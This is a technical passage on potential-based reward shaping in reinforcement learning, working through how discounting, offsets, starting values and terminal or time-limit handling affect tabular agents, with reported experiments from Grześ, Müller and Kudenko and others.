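Too much optimism still wastes time. If the known route is worth 5 and there are no rewards on the way to an unknown state, an R-max agent with a Vmax of 10 will travel up to six steps to reach that state. Adding a potential of 10 to every unknown state raises the limit to 13 steps. Grześ's condition preserves the guarantee in both cases, but the agent with the added potential may search a much larger area before it uses the known route.

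### What shaping does for epsilon-greedy exploration

Epsilon-greedy agents explore by chance, so one might expect a good potential to make those chance moves more productive. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, reached the opposite conclusion. They defined a quantity, the myopic exploration gap, that measures how easily random deviations from the agent's current policy reveal a better one. It compares the current policy with an alternative and divides the gain in return by √c:

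(return of the alternative − return of the current policy) / √c

Here c is the smallest factor, at least 1, that compensates for how rarely the exploring agent visits the states and actions that the two policies use. The gap is the largest value of this ratio over all alternatives. The number of episodes needed to reject a poor policy is proportional to 1/gap², and Dann and colleagues proved a nearly matching lower bound.

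Dann and colleagues consider episodes of fixed length without discounting, with a potential of zero at the start and end of each episode. Shaping then leaves the return of every policy unchanged. When the agent keeps its values in a table, the gap depends on rewards only through these returns, so shaping does not change the gap either. They therefore attribute the speed-ups seen in practice to optimistic or pessimistic starting values. This agrees with Wiewiora's theorem for tabular Q-learning with a fixed potential. The result about the gap does not necessarily hold for neural networks, where the gap also depends on which value functions the network can represent.

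Their example is a tree in which the agent chooses between two branches at each level and receives a reward of 1 only at one particular leaf. Each state on the correct path after the first has a potential of 1, and all other states have a potential of 0. These potentials equal the true optimal values everywhere except at the root. The agent now earns +1 for the first correct turn and −1 for any later wrong turn. At the rewarded leaf, the potential drops back to 0, which cancels the reward.

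If all Q-values start at 0, the estimate for a wrong turn on the path soon falls to −1, while the estimate for the correct turn stays at 0. The agent rules out the wrong turns one by one and learns the path, which takes on the order of H/ε episodes, where H is the number of levels. If all Q-values start at −1, the estimate for the wrong turn is again −1, but so is the estimate for the correct turn, because it leads to a state whose actions are still valued at −1. The agent can't tell the two turns apart and must guess at each branch after the first, which takes at least 2ᴴ⁻² episodes. With the same potential, a tree with 30 levels and ε = 0.1 takes on the order of 300 episodes from a start of 0 and at least 268 million from a start of −1.

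## Positive and negative potentials when rewards are discounted

A designer can build a potential from the distance to the goal in two ways. The potential can rise from 0 at the farthest state to its highest value at the goal, or it can be 0 at the goal and minus the distance at every other state. The difference between any two neighbouring states is the same in both versions, so they give identical shaping rewards when γ is 1. When γ is below 1, the shaping rewards differ, and on long routes the negative version can keep an agent from reaching the goal at all.

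Grześ's doctoral thesis, *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis* (2010), which builds on joint work with Daniel Kudenko, derives where positive and negative potentials each go wrong and measures how much this harms learning.

### Equal rankings, unequal rewards

Write d(s) for the straight-line distance from state s to the goal, and d_max for the largest such distance. The two potentials are

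Φ⁺(s) = d_max − d(s)

Φ⁻(s) = −d(s)

The second potential is the first minus d_max, which adds (1 − γ)d_max to the shaping reward of every move. In a corridor of 16 steps with γ = 0.9, this adds 1.6 per move. These rows come from Grześ's table for that corridor. "Forward" is the move from the position shown to the next one, and "back" is the same move reversed.

| Position | Φ⁺ | Forward with Φ⁺ | Back with Φ⁺ | Φ⁻ | Forward with Φ⁻ | Back with Φ⁻ |
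|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −1.0 | −16 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.4 | −1.5 | −11 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.3 | −1.6 | −10 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | −1.9 | −7 | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| 10 | 10 | −0.1 | −2.0 | −6 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| 15 | 15 | −0.6 | −2.5 | −1 | 1.0 | −0.9 |

A forward step in the last third of the corridor earns a negative shaping reward under the positive potential. The negative potential gives every forward step a positive shaping reward, but it also gives one to backward steps far from the goal.

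### Three conditions and a limit on distance

Take two neighbouring states, with s′ one step closer to the goal than s. Grześ set three conditions for the shaping reward:

- F(s, s′) ≥ 0, so that progress earns no penalty
- F(s′, s) ≤ 0, so that retreat earns no reward
- F(s, s) ≤ 0, so that standing still, for instance by walking into a wall, earns no reward

For the positive potential, let Φ(s) = n and Φ(s′) = n + 1. The first condition becomes

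γ(n + 1) − n ≥ 0, or n ≤ γ/(1 − γ)

The limit is 9 steps at γ = 0.9, 19 at γ = 0.95 and 99 at γ = 0.99. A potential that reaches 1,000 requires a γ of about 0.999. The other two conditions always hold, because the agent earns γn − (n + 1) for retreating and −(1 − γ)n for standing still.

The negative potential is minus the distance to the goal, so a step from distance n + 1 to distance n has Φ(s) = −(n + 1) and Φ(s′) = −n. The agent earns (1 − γ)n + 1 for this step, which is always positive. For the reverse step it earns n − γ(n + 1), which is zero or negative only if n ≤ γ/(1 − γ), the same limit as before. For standing still at distance d it earns (1 − γ)d, which is positive in every state except the goal, so the third condition fails in all of those states.

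The positive potential therefore fails near the goal on a long route, and the negative one fails far from the goal, where the agent starts. Scaling either potential up or down doesn't change where it begins to fail, because the sign of F stays the same.

### Why the optimal policy survives

Policy invariance still holds, because every policy collects the same discounted total of shaping rewards from a given state. With the negative potential, an agent that walks straight from the far end of the 16-step corridor to the goal earns shaping rewards of 2.5, 2.4 and so on down to 1.0, with a discounted sum of exactly 16. An agent that starts in the same place but paces between positions 0 and 1 forever earns 2.5, 0.6, 2.5, 0.6 and so on, and its discounted sum is also 16.

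After two steps, the walker has 4.66 and the pacing agent has 3.04. The pacing agent makes up the 1.62 difference over all later steps, because it stays where the shaping rewards are high.

An agent early in learning has not seen that future. Suppose it uses Q-learning with α = 0.1, every Q-value starts at 0, and the task gives no reward before the goal. Moving from 0 to 1 raises the value of that action to 0.25. If the agent then steps back, the value of going back becomes 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.9 × 0.25), or about 0.08. The untried forward action still has a value of 0, so the agent will prefer to go back on its next visit to 1. Each time it repeats this loop, the value of going back rises further towards 15. A random forward step late in training raises the value of the forward action only from 0 to 0.24, so the agent continues to move between 0 and 1.

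The positive potential has the opposite problem. At position 10, a step forward earns −0.1, so the first try lowers the value of this correct action to −0.01, below that of the untried actions. The agent then tries the wrong action, receives −1.9 and learns that forward was better. These detours slow the agent because they recur over many states and visits, but they don't trap it.

Grześ drew the same conclusion from Wiewiora's theorem: an unshaped agent with the corresponding starting values would meet the same problems.

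### Three domains and one learner

Grześ tested both potentials in three tasks, chosen so that straight-line distance would be a very good guide in the first and a poor one in the last.

The random walk is a chain of states with the start at the left end and the goal at the right. The agent can move left or right, and each move has a 20% chance of going in the opposite direction. Distance to the goal is an almost perfect guide. Grześ could vary the length of the chain without changing anything else.

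Maze is a 25-by-25 grid with walls, enlarged from the 15-by-15 maze that Asmuth and colleagues used. The agent moves in the direction it intends 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. Straight-line distance ignores the walls but guides the agent in roughly the right direction.

S-maze comes from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. Grześ divided each of its 54 squares into 64, which gave 3,456 states, and allowed eight directions of movement. A move fails 20% of the time and produces one of the other outcomes at random. Following the straight-line distance to the goal leads the agent into dead ends, and it has to move away from the goal for several steps to get out.

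The learner used SARSA with an epsilon-greedy rule. From the first episode to the last, the exploration rate ε fell linearly from 0.3 to 0.01 and the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01. All Q-values started at 0 unless he said otherwise. He took these settings from common practice and did not tune them, so the exact lengths at which learning broke down are specific to this learner.

With γ = 1 and a step reward, the positive and negative potentials performed identically in all three domains, and both outperformed the unshaped agent. (A goal reward makes no sense at γ = 1 because every route that reaches the goal has a return of 1.) Any difference between the two potentials when γ < 1 is therefore due to discounting.

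### Results with a step reward

Grześ ran random walks of 8 to 128 states at γ = 0.95. With 8 states, both potentials sped up learning by a similar amount. As the chain grew, the positive potential's advantage over no shaping shrank, and at 32 states the negative potential was clearly better. At 40 states the negative potential did very well for about 200 episodes. Then the episodes began to lengthen, although the agent still reached the goal. On longer chains learning did not converge, and Grześ reports unfinished episodes of millions of steps.

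The three conditions alone don't explain why a negative potential should do better at 32 states, where it already breaks two of them. They leave out the task's own reward, which Müller and Kudenko later added. When all Q-values start at 0, the sign of r + F is what matters.

With a step reward of −1, the positive potential gives every forward step a total reward of −(1 − γ)Φ⁺(s′), which is never above zero. The first try of each action therefore lowers its estimate or leaves it at 0, and the agent has to work through its actions much as it would without shaping. The negative potential gives a forward step a total of (1 − γ)n, where n is the distance left after the step. The difference of 1 in potential between neighbouring states cancels the step reward, and the remainder is positive until the last step. A backward step from distance n gets a total of (1 − γ)n − γ − 1, which is positive only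 when n exceeds (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), or 39 at γ = 0.95.

That figure is close to the length at which the experiments broke down. It cannot be the full explanation, because moves were partly random and standing still at the far end would already be rewarding beyond 20 steps. But it explains how one potential could be the better choice at 32 states and useless at slightly more.

The positive potential performed significantly worse than the negative one in Maze at γ = 0.95 and in S-maze at γ = 0.99, but the negative potential did not converge in S-maze at γ = 0.95. Scaling up the positive potential also helped on a short chain of 16 states, where a scale factor of 3 made it perform as well as the negative one.

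### Results with a goal reward

When the only reward is at the goal, no −1 per step offsets the shaping reward that the negative potential can give for moving away from the goal. Any step away from the goal that starts more than γ/(1 − γ) steps from it then has a positive total reward. At γ = 0.95 that limit is 19 steps, compared with 39 with the −1 reward.

The negative potential failed correspondingly earlier. With 8 states it worked as well as the positive one. With 16 it helped at first but ended up worse than no shaping, and with 32 or more the agent could not reach the goal in a reasonable time. In Maze at γ = 0.95, the agent started well, then wandered through long episodes, and settled down only after about 3,000 episodes. At γ = 0.8 learning never converged. In S-maze the negative potential failed at all three discount factors Grześ tried (0.9, 0.95 and 0.99).

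With the positive potential, the agent reached the goal but often ended up with a worse policy than it did without shaping. On the 128-state walk at γ = 0.95, the shaped agent did much better at first, while the unshaped agent was still wandering at random, but significantly worse later. In Maze, the shaped agent's episodes became longer than the unshaped agent's after about 100 episodes.

Starting values explain this reversal. By Wiewiora's theorem, the shaped agent on the 128-state walk learns as if its estimates near the goal had started above 100, although no state in the task is worth more than 1. Those estimates rise toward the goal, so the agent heads there early on. It then has to unlearn a large overestimate in nearly every state, like the optimistic agents in Matignon and colleagues' maze. At position 100, a correct step earns a shaping reward of −4.05, about four times the size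 of the reward for finishing.

For the negative potential, Grześ found that raising the Q-table's starting values above zero let the agent reach the goal on both the random walk and S-maze. He gives 100 as an example starting value. Under a goal reward, this puts every state less than 100 steps from the goal above the break-even value of 0, so the agent explores instead of circling. On a 128-state walk, the states at the far end would still be below break-even.

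He also tried a more direct repair, setting F(s, s) to 0 and changing nothing else, because standing still earns a reward with the negative potential. The agent kept circling, since moving back and forth between two far-off states still earned a reward. The same change damaged the positive potential, which had worked until then. In S-maze at γ = 0.95, very long episodes appeared after about 900 episodes. Suppose the best value estimate in a state facing a wall has fallen to −0.5. Bumping into the wall now gives a reward of 0, so the target for that action is 0.95 × (−0.5), or −0.475. Each bump raises the estimate slightly, and the agent learns to prefer the wall. The positive potential's small penalty for standing still had been preventing this.

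### Leaving out the discount factor

Since the two potentials agree at γ = 1, Grześ tried computing the shaping reward as if γ were 1, while the agent went on discounting as before:

F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding a constant to the potential now leaves the shaping rewards unchanged, so positive and negative potentials give the same rewards. Progress always brings a positive reward, retreat always brings a penalty of the same size, and standing still brings no reward.

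The form worked well on the simpler domains. Both potentials gave the same speed-up on the 40-state random walk, where the negative one had been unstable, and both converged at 128 states. They were also equally good in Maze with either task reward. Both still failed in S-maze. The agent got stuck in a corner from the first episodes under a step reward, while under a goal reward it learned for a few hundred episodes and then got stuck in the same corner.

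The price is policy invariance. The undiscounted form equals the standard one plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), a bonus at every step for being in a state with a high potential. Grześ's proof adds these bonuses up. With the standard form, shaping changes the optimal Q-value of action a in state s₀ by −Φ(s₀), whatever the action. With the undiscounted form, there is an extra term:

A(s₀, a) = (1/γ − 1) E[γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + γ³Φ(s₃) + …]

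where E is the expected value over the states that follow. Different actions lead to different states, so A can differ between them and reverse their order.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the goal reward is 1. One action leads from a state with potential 0 into a dead end with potential 3, where the agent can stay forever. Another action starts a ten-step route through states with potential 0 to the goal, which has potential 4. With the undiscounted form, the dead end is worth 3 and the route to the goal is worth (1 + 4) × 0.9⁹, or about 1.9, so the best policy is to stay in the dead end. The standard form gives 2.7 for entering the dead end and −0.3 for every step spent there, which adds up to zero after discounting.

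The apparent learning failure in S-maze may therefore have been, at least in part, a correct solution to the altered task. Grześ, however, attributed it to the dead end and the poor distance estimate.

He argued that A is small when γ is close to 1, which is true of episodes that are short compared with 1/(1 − γ). But an agent that enters a state and stays there forever collects exactly that state's potential, whatever the value of γ. He had a stronger practical argument for the undiscounted form, which is that in a task too large for anyone to expect to find the optimal policy, learning a fairly good policy quickly may be more useful than having a guarantee about an optimal policy the agent never reaches.

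The discount factor is also missing from some rewards that language models write for reinforcement learning agents. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards do not enforce the discount correction, so it does not claim policy invariance for them. It also warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes.

### Potentials that grow exponentially

A positive potential fails near the goal because the penalty from discounting, (1 − γ)Φ(s), grows with each step toward the goal, while the gain from each step stays the same. If the gain grew at the same rate, the sign of the shaping reward would not depend on the agent's distance from the goal.

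Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023), in *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, built such a potential for agents that follow a plan, which is a list of subgoals computed from a human expert's description of the task. Earlier work had made the potential proportional to the number of subgoals reached. They made it exponential:

Φ(s) = R · bᵏ / bᴷ

Here R is the goal reward, k the number of subgoals reached, K the length of the plan and b a base greater than 1. Terminal states have a potential of 0. Reaching the next subgoal earns a shaping reward proportional to bᵏ(γb − 1), which is positive at every stage if

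b > 1/γ

With γ = 0.99, the base has to exceed about 1.0101.

Grześ had already encountered this condition in another form. He considered potentials that shrink by a constant factor κ with each step away from the goal, and found that positive ones satisfy all three conditions if γ ≥ κ. When κ = γ, a step toward the goal gives a shaping reward of exactly zero. The true values in a deterministic task with a goal reward follow this same pattern, since each step away from the goal multiplies them by γ. A potential must therefore rise more steeply toward the goal than the true values to give a positive reward for progress.

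Plans add a second difficulty, because an agent may need many moves to get from one subgoal to the next, and each of them costs (1 − γ)Φ(s). Müller and colleagues calculated how many moves the agent can make after reaching a subgoal before its discounted shaping rewards, counted from that moment, add up to less than zero:

n = log(Φ_before / Φ_after) / log γ − 1

For a linear potential at γ = 0.99, this allows 67 moves after the second subgoal, 8 after the eleventh and 3 after the twenty-first. An exponential potential with b = 32 allows 343 after each of them. A linear potential can therefore discourage an agent long before it reaches the 99-step limit.

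Their experiments with Q-learning support this. Each condition had ten runs of 500,000 steps at γ = 0.99. In a household task, where a robot fetches keys, unlocks two doors and recharges itself, both potentials led to reliable success, but the exponential one did so sooner. The researchers then added ten useless subgoals to the plan. With the linear potential, the success rate stayed at zero throughout training, while the exponential one still worked. In a crafting task with some subgoals in the wrong order, all ten exponential runs solved the task reliably after 150,000 steps. Only one linear run solved it, and it did so unreliably and at the very end of training.

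They also varied the base in the original household task. Agents with b = 1.01, just below the required value, never solved it. Agents with larger bases ended with success rates between 0.8 and 1.0, and the differences among these rates were small enough to be due to chance.

Müller and Kudenko extended the idea to potentials that change by any amount, not just one subgoal at a time. They raised b to the power of an existing potential, so an improvement of δ multiplies the new potential by b^δ. The condition becomes γb^δ > 1, and it must hold for the smallest improvement that should count as progress.

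Crossing their 25-by-25 grid takes 48 steps, so a distance potential that runs from 0 to 1 rises by 1/48 with each step. With b = 32, each step multiplies the exponential potential by about 1.075, which is enough for γ = 0.95, where the factor must exceed 1.053. At γ = 0.9 the factor would have to exceed 1.11, which requires a base of at least 158. An agent with zero starting values and a goal reward learned the grid quickly with the exponential potential. But all their main experiments used exponential potentials, so those experiments don't show how much of the success came from the exponential form.

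The condition does not depend on the current potential only if the task reward per step equals (1 − γ) times the starting value. With a starting value of 0, a goal reward meets this requirement, but a step reward does not unless the designer corrects the mismatch with an offset. The mismatch matters because exponential potentials are tiny early on. In the plan version with b = 32, the potential ten subgoals before the end of the plan is about 10⁻¹⁵ of the goal reward. A difference that small can determine which action the agent prefers if nothing else affects the Q-values, but it has practically no influence next to a reward of −1 on every step.

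More recent work does not always impose a growth condition. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used a vision-language model's comparisons to train a network that scores images of a robot's progress, then mapped the score to a potential between 0 and 0.9. If γ were 0.99, a move from a state with potential 0.8 would earn a positive shaping reward only if it raised the potential by more than about 0.008. Their agents still learned faster than unshaped ones on most of the robot-arm and kitchen tasks, so a potential can help even if it doesn't guarantee a positive shaping reward for every small improvement.

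## Shifting a potential by a constant, and what happens when an episode ends

A positive and a negative distance potential differ only by a constant, and the designer is free to choose that constant. Adding an offset K to the potential of every non-terminal state changes the shaping reward for a step between two such states to

γ[Φ(s′) + K] − [Φ(s) + K] = F(s, s′) + (γ − 1)K

The offset matters only when γ is below 1. It can then determine whether a good move looks better or worse after the agent first tries it. Müller and Kudenko derived an offset that keeps a good move from looking worse, but it distorts the reward for the last step of an episode.

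### An offset that matches the starting values

Suppose every Q-value starts at Q_init and every step earns the task reward r. By the first-update argument that gave the break-even value, the first try of a move into an unvisited, non-terminal state raises its Q-value if

r + F > (1 − γ)Q_init

A potential guides the agent best if this happens exactly when F is positive. Müller and Kudenko therefore add a constant b to the reward for each non-terminal step:

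b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r

The condition then reduces to F > 0. Since an offset K adds (γ − 1)K to each step, the offset that produces b is

K = b/(γ − 1) = r/(1 − γ) − Q_init

The constant added to the potential is the break-even value minus the starting value. By Wiewiora's theorem, the agent then learns as if its Q-values had started at the break-even value plus the original potential.

In the five-position corridor with γ = 0.9, a step reward of −1 and starting values of 0, the offset is −10. Without it, the correct move from 2 to 3 earns 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, so the agent's estimate of that move falls. With the offset, the move earns 0.7 and the estimate rises, while moving back from 3 to 2 earns −1.2. The offset corrects only the level of the potential, so a step whose original F had the wrong sign still has the wrong sign.

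### Tests on a 25-by-25 grid

Müller and Kudenko's first test, described in the first section, used the true optimal values as the potential and compared starting values of −1, 0 and 1. With this potential, every optimal move earns a total reward of exactly 0, and every other move earns less. Agents that started at 0 were slow to settle because an optimal move keeps its value of 0 after the agent tries it, so the agent can't tell it from one it has never tried.

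A starting value slightly below zero breaks the tie, because the first try of an optimal move then raises its value above those of the untried actions. If γ is 0.95, any starting value between about −0.09 and 0 works throughout the grid. Below that range, bumping into a wall in the starting corner also raises that action's value. The paper reports that a fourth starting value solved the problem. It prints this value as 0.01 but calls it pessimistic, which fits only −0.01. From 0.01, the first try of an optimal move would lower its value to 0.00995, below those of the untried actions.

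The second test compared offsets directly. The agent used Q-learning with γ = 0.95, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, and a time limit ended each episode after 250 steps. The potential came from the number of moves to the goal, which is a perfect guide on an empty grid, and grew exponentially in the way the previous section described. Müller and Kudenko tried three starting values under both a goal reward and a step reward, with five runs per condition. The formula gives these offsets:

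| Starting value | Offset under a goal reward | Offset under a step reward |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −19 |
| 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 1 | −1 | −21 |

Under the goal reward, agents with the matching offset soon learned the shortest route. With every other offset tested, performance did not improve in 250,000 steps, even though the potential ranked every state correctly.

An offset that is wrong by 1 changes the reward for each step by only 0.05, but that is still more than the shaping reward for the first step from the starting corner towards the goal, which is at most about 0.02. With starting values of 1 and no offset, the target for that correct step is at most 0.02 + 0.95 = 0.97, so the step's estimated value falls.

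Under the step reward, the matching offset was again the only one that led to the shortest route within the training time, but some of its five runs converged very quickly and others not at all. A few runs with the wrong offset began to improve near the end of training, which Müller and Kudenko attribute to the optimistic start that a reward of −1 per step creates. The failures with the matching offset come from how shaping treats the end of an episode.

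### The term left over at the end

For an episode of N steps, the telescoping sum from the first section stops at the last state. Grześ wrote the shaped return as

U_Φ = U + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

where U is the return from the task's own rewards. The last term is the same for every policy, but the middle term depends on where and when the episode ends, and so on the agent's choices.

His example has one state with potential 0 and two actions, each leading to a different terminal state. The first terminal state gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent learns to prefer the first terminal state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109.

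Researchers took three attempts to find the right condition for the end of an episode. According to Grześ's conference slides, Ng and colleagues required zero shaping reward for leaving a goal state, where the agent takes no actions anyway. Grześ's thesis set the shaping reward for the final step to zero. That fails if the states just before the two endings have potentials of 1,000 and 10, because the agent earns 1,000γ for entering the first and no later step cancels it. His 2017 paper requires the last state's potential to be zero. The shaping reward for the final step is then −Φ(s), which cancels the potential the agent has built up.

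The rule covers every state where an episode stops, including one where a time limit cuts it off. If the agent passes through the same state in the middle of another episode, the state keeps its usual potential. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes this as a time-dependent potential and notes that the rule works even when episodes vary in length. Bahrpeyma points out that a designer who learns the potential from data must explicitly set it to zero when an episode ends, because training won't necessarily produce that value.

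Grześ also showed that the leftover term can create a new equilibrium among several learners. In a two-step game for two agents, the endings give rewards of 10, 9 and −10. Without shaping, no equilibrium leads to −10, because the first agent can switch to the path that gives 9. A large enough potential on the −10 ending makes it an equilibrium for both agents to go there.

### What the last step teaches the agent

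Setting the last potential to zero preserves the optimal policy, but it can make the final step's reward much larger in magnitude than all the others. If the corridor has an offset of 10, a goal reward of 1 and a terminal goal at position 4, then position 3 has a potential of 13 and the step into the goal earns 1 − 13 = −12. With α = 0.1 and starting values of 0, the first step into the goal lowers that action's value to −1.2. Stepping back to position 2 earns −2.2, which lowers that action's value to only −0.22. After trying each move once, the agent therefore prefers to move away from the goal.

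With an offset of −10, position 3 has a potential of −7 and the step into the goal earns 8. Falling through a trapdoor at the same position would earn 7. Both moves appear excellent, and the difference of 1 between their rewards is small compared with either reward.

*Reward Machines* (2020) describes tasks as small automata. In one of its examples, an agent has to fetch coffee in an office without breaking any decorations, and breaking one ends the episode. The automatically computed potentials are negative, so breaking a decoration earns a shaping reward of 0.9 or 1.0. According to the paper, the designer can't give good and bad endings different potentials, because the guarantee requires the same value for all of them.

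Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this effect on their grid with a strip of lava, where both distance potentials run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Halfway along, stepping into lava earns a shaping reward of about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same discounted shaping total, so only the task's own reward separates them. They counted the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 training steps, for agents that saw either a 7-by-7 or a 5-by-5 patch of the grid:

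| Reward | Deaths, 7-by-7 view | Deaths, 5-by-5 view |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Shortest-path potential | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Straight-line potential | 53.3% | 58.2% |

The reward for dying can't explain the whole pattern, since both potentials are negative but the straight-line one caused more deaths. The straight-line potential also doesn't account for the lava when it directs the agent towards the goal. Early deaths did not necessarily mean slow learning, since agents with the shortest-path potential died more often than unshaped agents at first but learned the task faster.

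Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried an offset on the grid with a wall. With the smaller view, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned and moved in loops until time ran out. Their undiscounted reward for a timed-out episode was 2.5 to 2.8, compared with about 2.1 for one that reached the goal. An offset of 1 made the potential positive, so standing still earned a small negative shaping reward instead of a small positive one. Two of ten runs still never learned, and the average score was 0.61, against 0.65 before the offset and 0.94 without shaping. The offset also gave the step into the goal a shaping reward close to −1. The researchers designed this test after seeing the loops, and ten runs are too few to compare the two potentials precisely. Still, the result is some evidence that the small reward for standing still was not the only cause of the loops.

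### Runs that locked onto the time limit

The step-reward runs on Müller and Kudenko's grid failed because the shaping rewarded the agent for reaching the time limit as if it had reached the goal. With starting values of 0, the matching offset is −20. If the potential lies between 0 and 1 before the offset, any step that ends the episode earns between 18 and 19, including the task's −1. The goal is the only real terminal state, but an agent that hasn't found it reaches the time limit after 250 steps. The rule sets the potential to zero there too, so the agent receives this large reward for whatever move it makes last.

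At α = 0.1, a single cut-off raises the move's value from about 0 to nearly 2, while untried actions stay near 0. The agent returns to that square and moves back and forth around it. Most of these moves don't end the episode, so their values fall, but slowly. At γ = 0.95, each round trip between two squares removes about 0.5% of any value the two moves share, so more than half of it remains after 250 steps. The next cut-off then raises it again. Müller and Kudenko observed runs that kept moving into the square where an earlier episode had been cut off. They suggest longer episodes, to make it more likely that a long enough series of random moves frees the agent. Their neural-network agents did not show the problem.

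Wiewiora's theorem implies that an unshaped agent with starting values near −20 would fall into the same trap if it treated the time limit as a real ending. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) studied that mistake without shaping in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that if the task really lasts a fixed time, the agent needs to know how much time remains. If the limit exists only to restart training, the agent should keep the usual Q-learning target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), when time runs out. At a real terminal state, the target is r alone. *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard software interface for reinforcement learning tasks, makes the same distinction by reporting termination and truncation as separate signals.

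Pardo and colleagues tested the correction on a grid with a reward of −1 per step, starting values of 0 and a limit of 200 steps, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Their Q-learning agent also learned from a memory of earlier experiences. When it treated time limits as endings, it performed much worse with a larger memory. With the correction, it learned much faster, and the size of the memory had almost no effect. A false ending looks attractive to an agent that is penalized at every step because it seems to stop the penalties.

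For a shaped agent, there are two consistent ways to handle a step from s that reaches the limit in s′:

| Meaning of the time limit | Potential of s′ | Target for the last step |
|---|---|---|
| The task is over | 0 | r − Φ(s) |
| Training is interrupted | Φ(s′) | r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) |

Grześ's proof concerns the return up to the cut-off, so it doesn't conflict with the second row. In that row, the agent's value estimate for s′ stands in for the rest of the task, so the shaping rewards still cancel. A program that mixes the rows by setting the potential of s′ to zero but still adding γ max Q(s′, a′) makes the target wrong by −γΦ(s′). With a potential near −20 and γ = 0.95, that is a false bonus of about 19.

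If the goal is to learn the task without a time limit, using the second row removes the bonus that trapped Müller and Kudenko's agents, because the agent then gets the same reward for the cut-off step as for any other step between those squares. They didn't test this fix.

### How much the leftover term matters

Keeping the potential at a time limit without continuing the estimate leaves an often tiny term in the return. On Müller and Kudenko's grid, an offset of −20 contributes 20 × 0.95²⁵⁰, or about 0.00005, to the return from the start of an episode. Setting the potential to zero removes this term but gives a reward of 18 or 19 at the cut-off. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the potential at their limit of 324 steps. With γ = 0.99, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

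Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, worked out how long episodes must be for the leftover term to be harmless. For potentials between 0 and Φ_max and task rewards between 0 and R_max, the best policy stays best if the number of steps exceeds

log_γ [ gap / (Φ_max + R_max/(1 − γ)) ]

where the gap is the difference in expected return between the best policy and the second best. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a gap of 1, a potential of up to 100 requires 528 steps. A potential of up to 10,000 requires 918, so a potential 100 times larger needs episodes less than twice as long. For tasks where the aim is to reach a goal, they also proved that shaping preserves the ranking of all policies that get there within the time limit, without any change to the last potential.

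Some researchers deliberately drop the rule that sets the final potential to zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that, when the task rewards only reaching the goal, this rule gives the same return to every episode that fails to reach it. An agent that stops one step short of the goal gets the same return as one that never leaves the start. The paper therefore keeps the final potential, so that its guidance persists, and trains a second learner on the original task to recover the optimal policy.

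Canonaco and colleagues compared this method with ordinary shaped Q-learning in a grid of eight rooms, also without the zero rule. Ordinary shaping performed better over ten runs and needed only one learner. They attribute the better performance to the absence of harmful bias in goal-reaching tasks. None of these results measures the effect of an offset as large as −20.

### Adding the constant to the reward

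A designer can also leave out the potential and add a constant c to every reward. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* for agents that estimate values with neural networks. In a task that never ends, the constant adds c/(1 − γ) to every true value. An agent whose estimates start near zero therefore behaves as if they had started near −c/(1 − γ) in the original task, which is optimistic if c is negative and pessimistic if c is positive.

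Their experiments supported this account. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, a negative constant led to faster learning than a bonus for rarely visited states. Subtracting 0.5 from each reward also improved a neural-network agent on MountainCar (where an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill) and on four grid navigation tasks. A popular curiosity bonus, which starts out positive everywhere, made the same agent perform worse until Sun and colleagues subtracted enough to keep the bonus negative. When agents learned only from recorded data, positive constants helped and negative ones hurt.

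Sun and colleagues state that the constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Müller and Kudenko object that this omits the rule for terminal states. Adding c to every reward is the same as using a constant potential of c/(γ − 1), except on the last step, where the potential must drop to zero.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can either quit at once for a reward of 0 or walk ten steps to a goal worth 1. The table shows the effect of c = −0.5, which corresponds to a potential of 5.

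| Reward used in training | Return from quitting | Return from walking to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 subtracted from every step | −0.5 | −2.87 |
| Potential of 5, zero at the end | −5 | −4.61 |

Subtracting the constant makes quitting the best policy. But the potential subtracts 5 on the last step instead of 0.5, so both returns fall by 5 and the walk is still better than quitting by 0.39.

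In Sun and colleagues' maze and in MountainCar, the goal is the only terminal state, so a penalty on every step favours reaching the goal sooner. In their experiments with recorded data, they usually added 8 to every reward for the simulated hopping and walking robots. In the standard hopping task, an episode ends when the robot falls, so adding 8 also rewards the robot for staying upright. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the changed objective rather than the pessimistic start.

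The effect is clearer in imitation learning, where the agent infers its reward from demonstrations, so the level of that reward can be arbitrary. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), which infers rewards from human preferences, notes that when episodes vary in length, the choice of constant can decide whether ending an episode is desirable. One solution it gives is to continue each episode forever in an extra state with a reward of 0, which gives all other rewards a fixed reference point.

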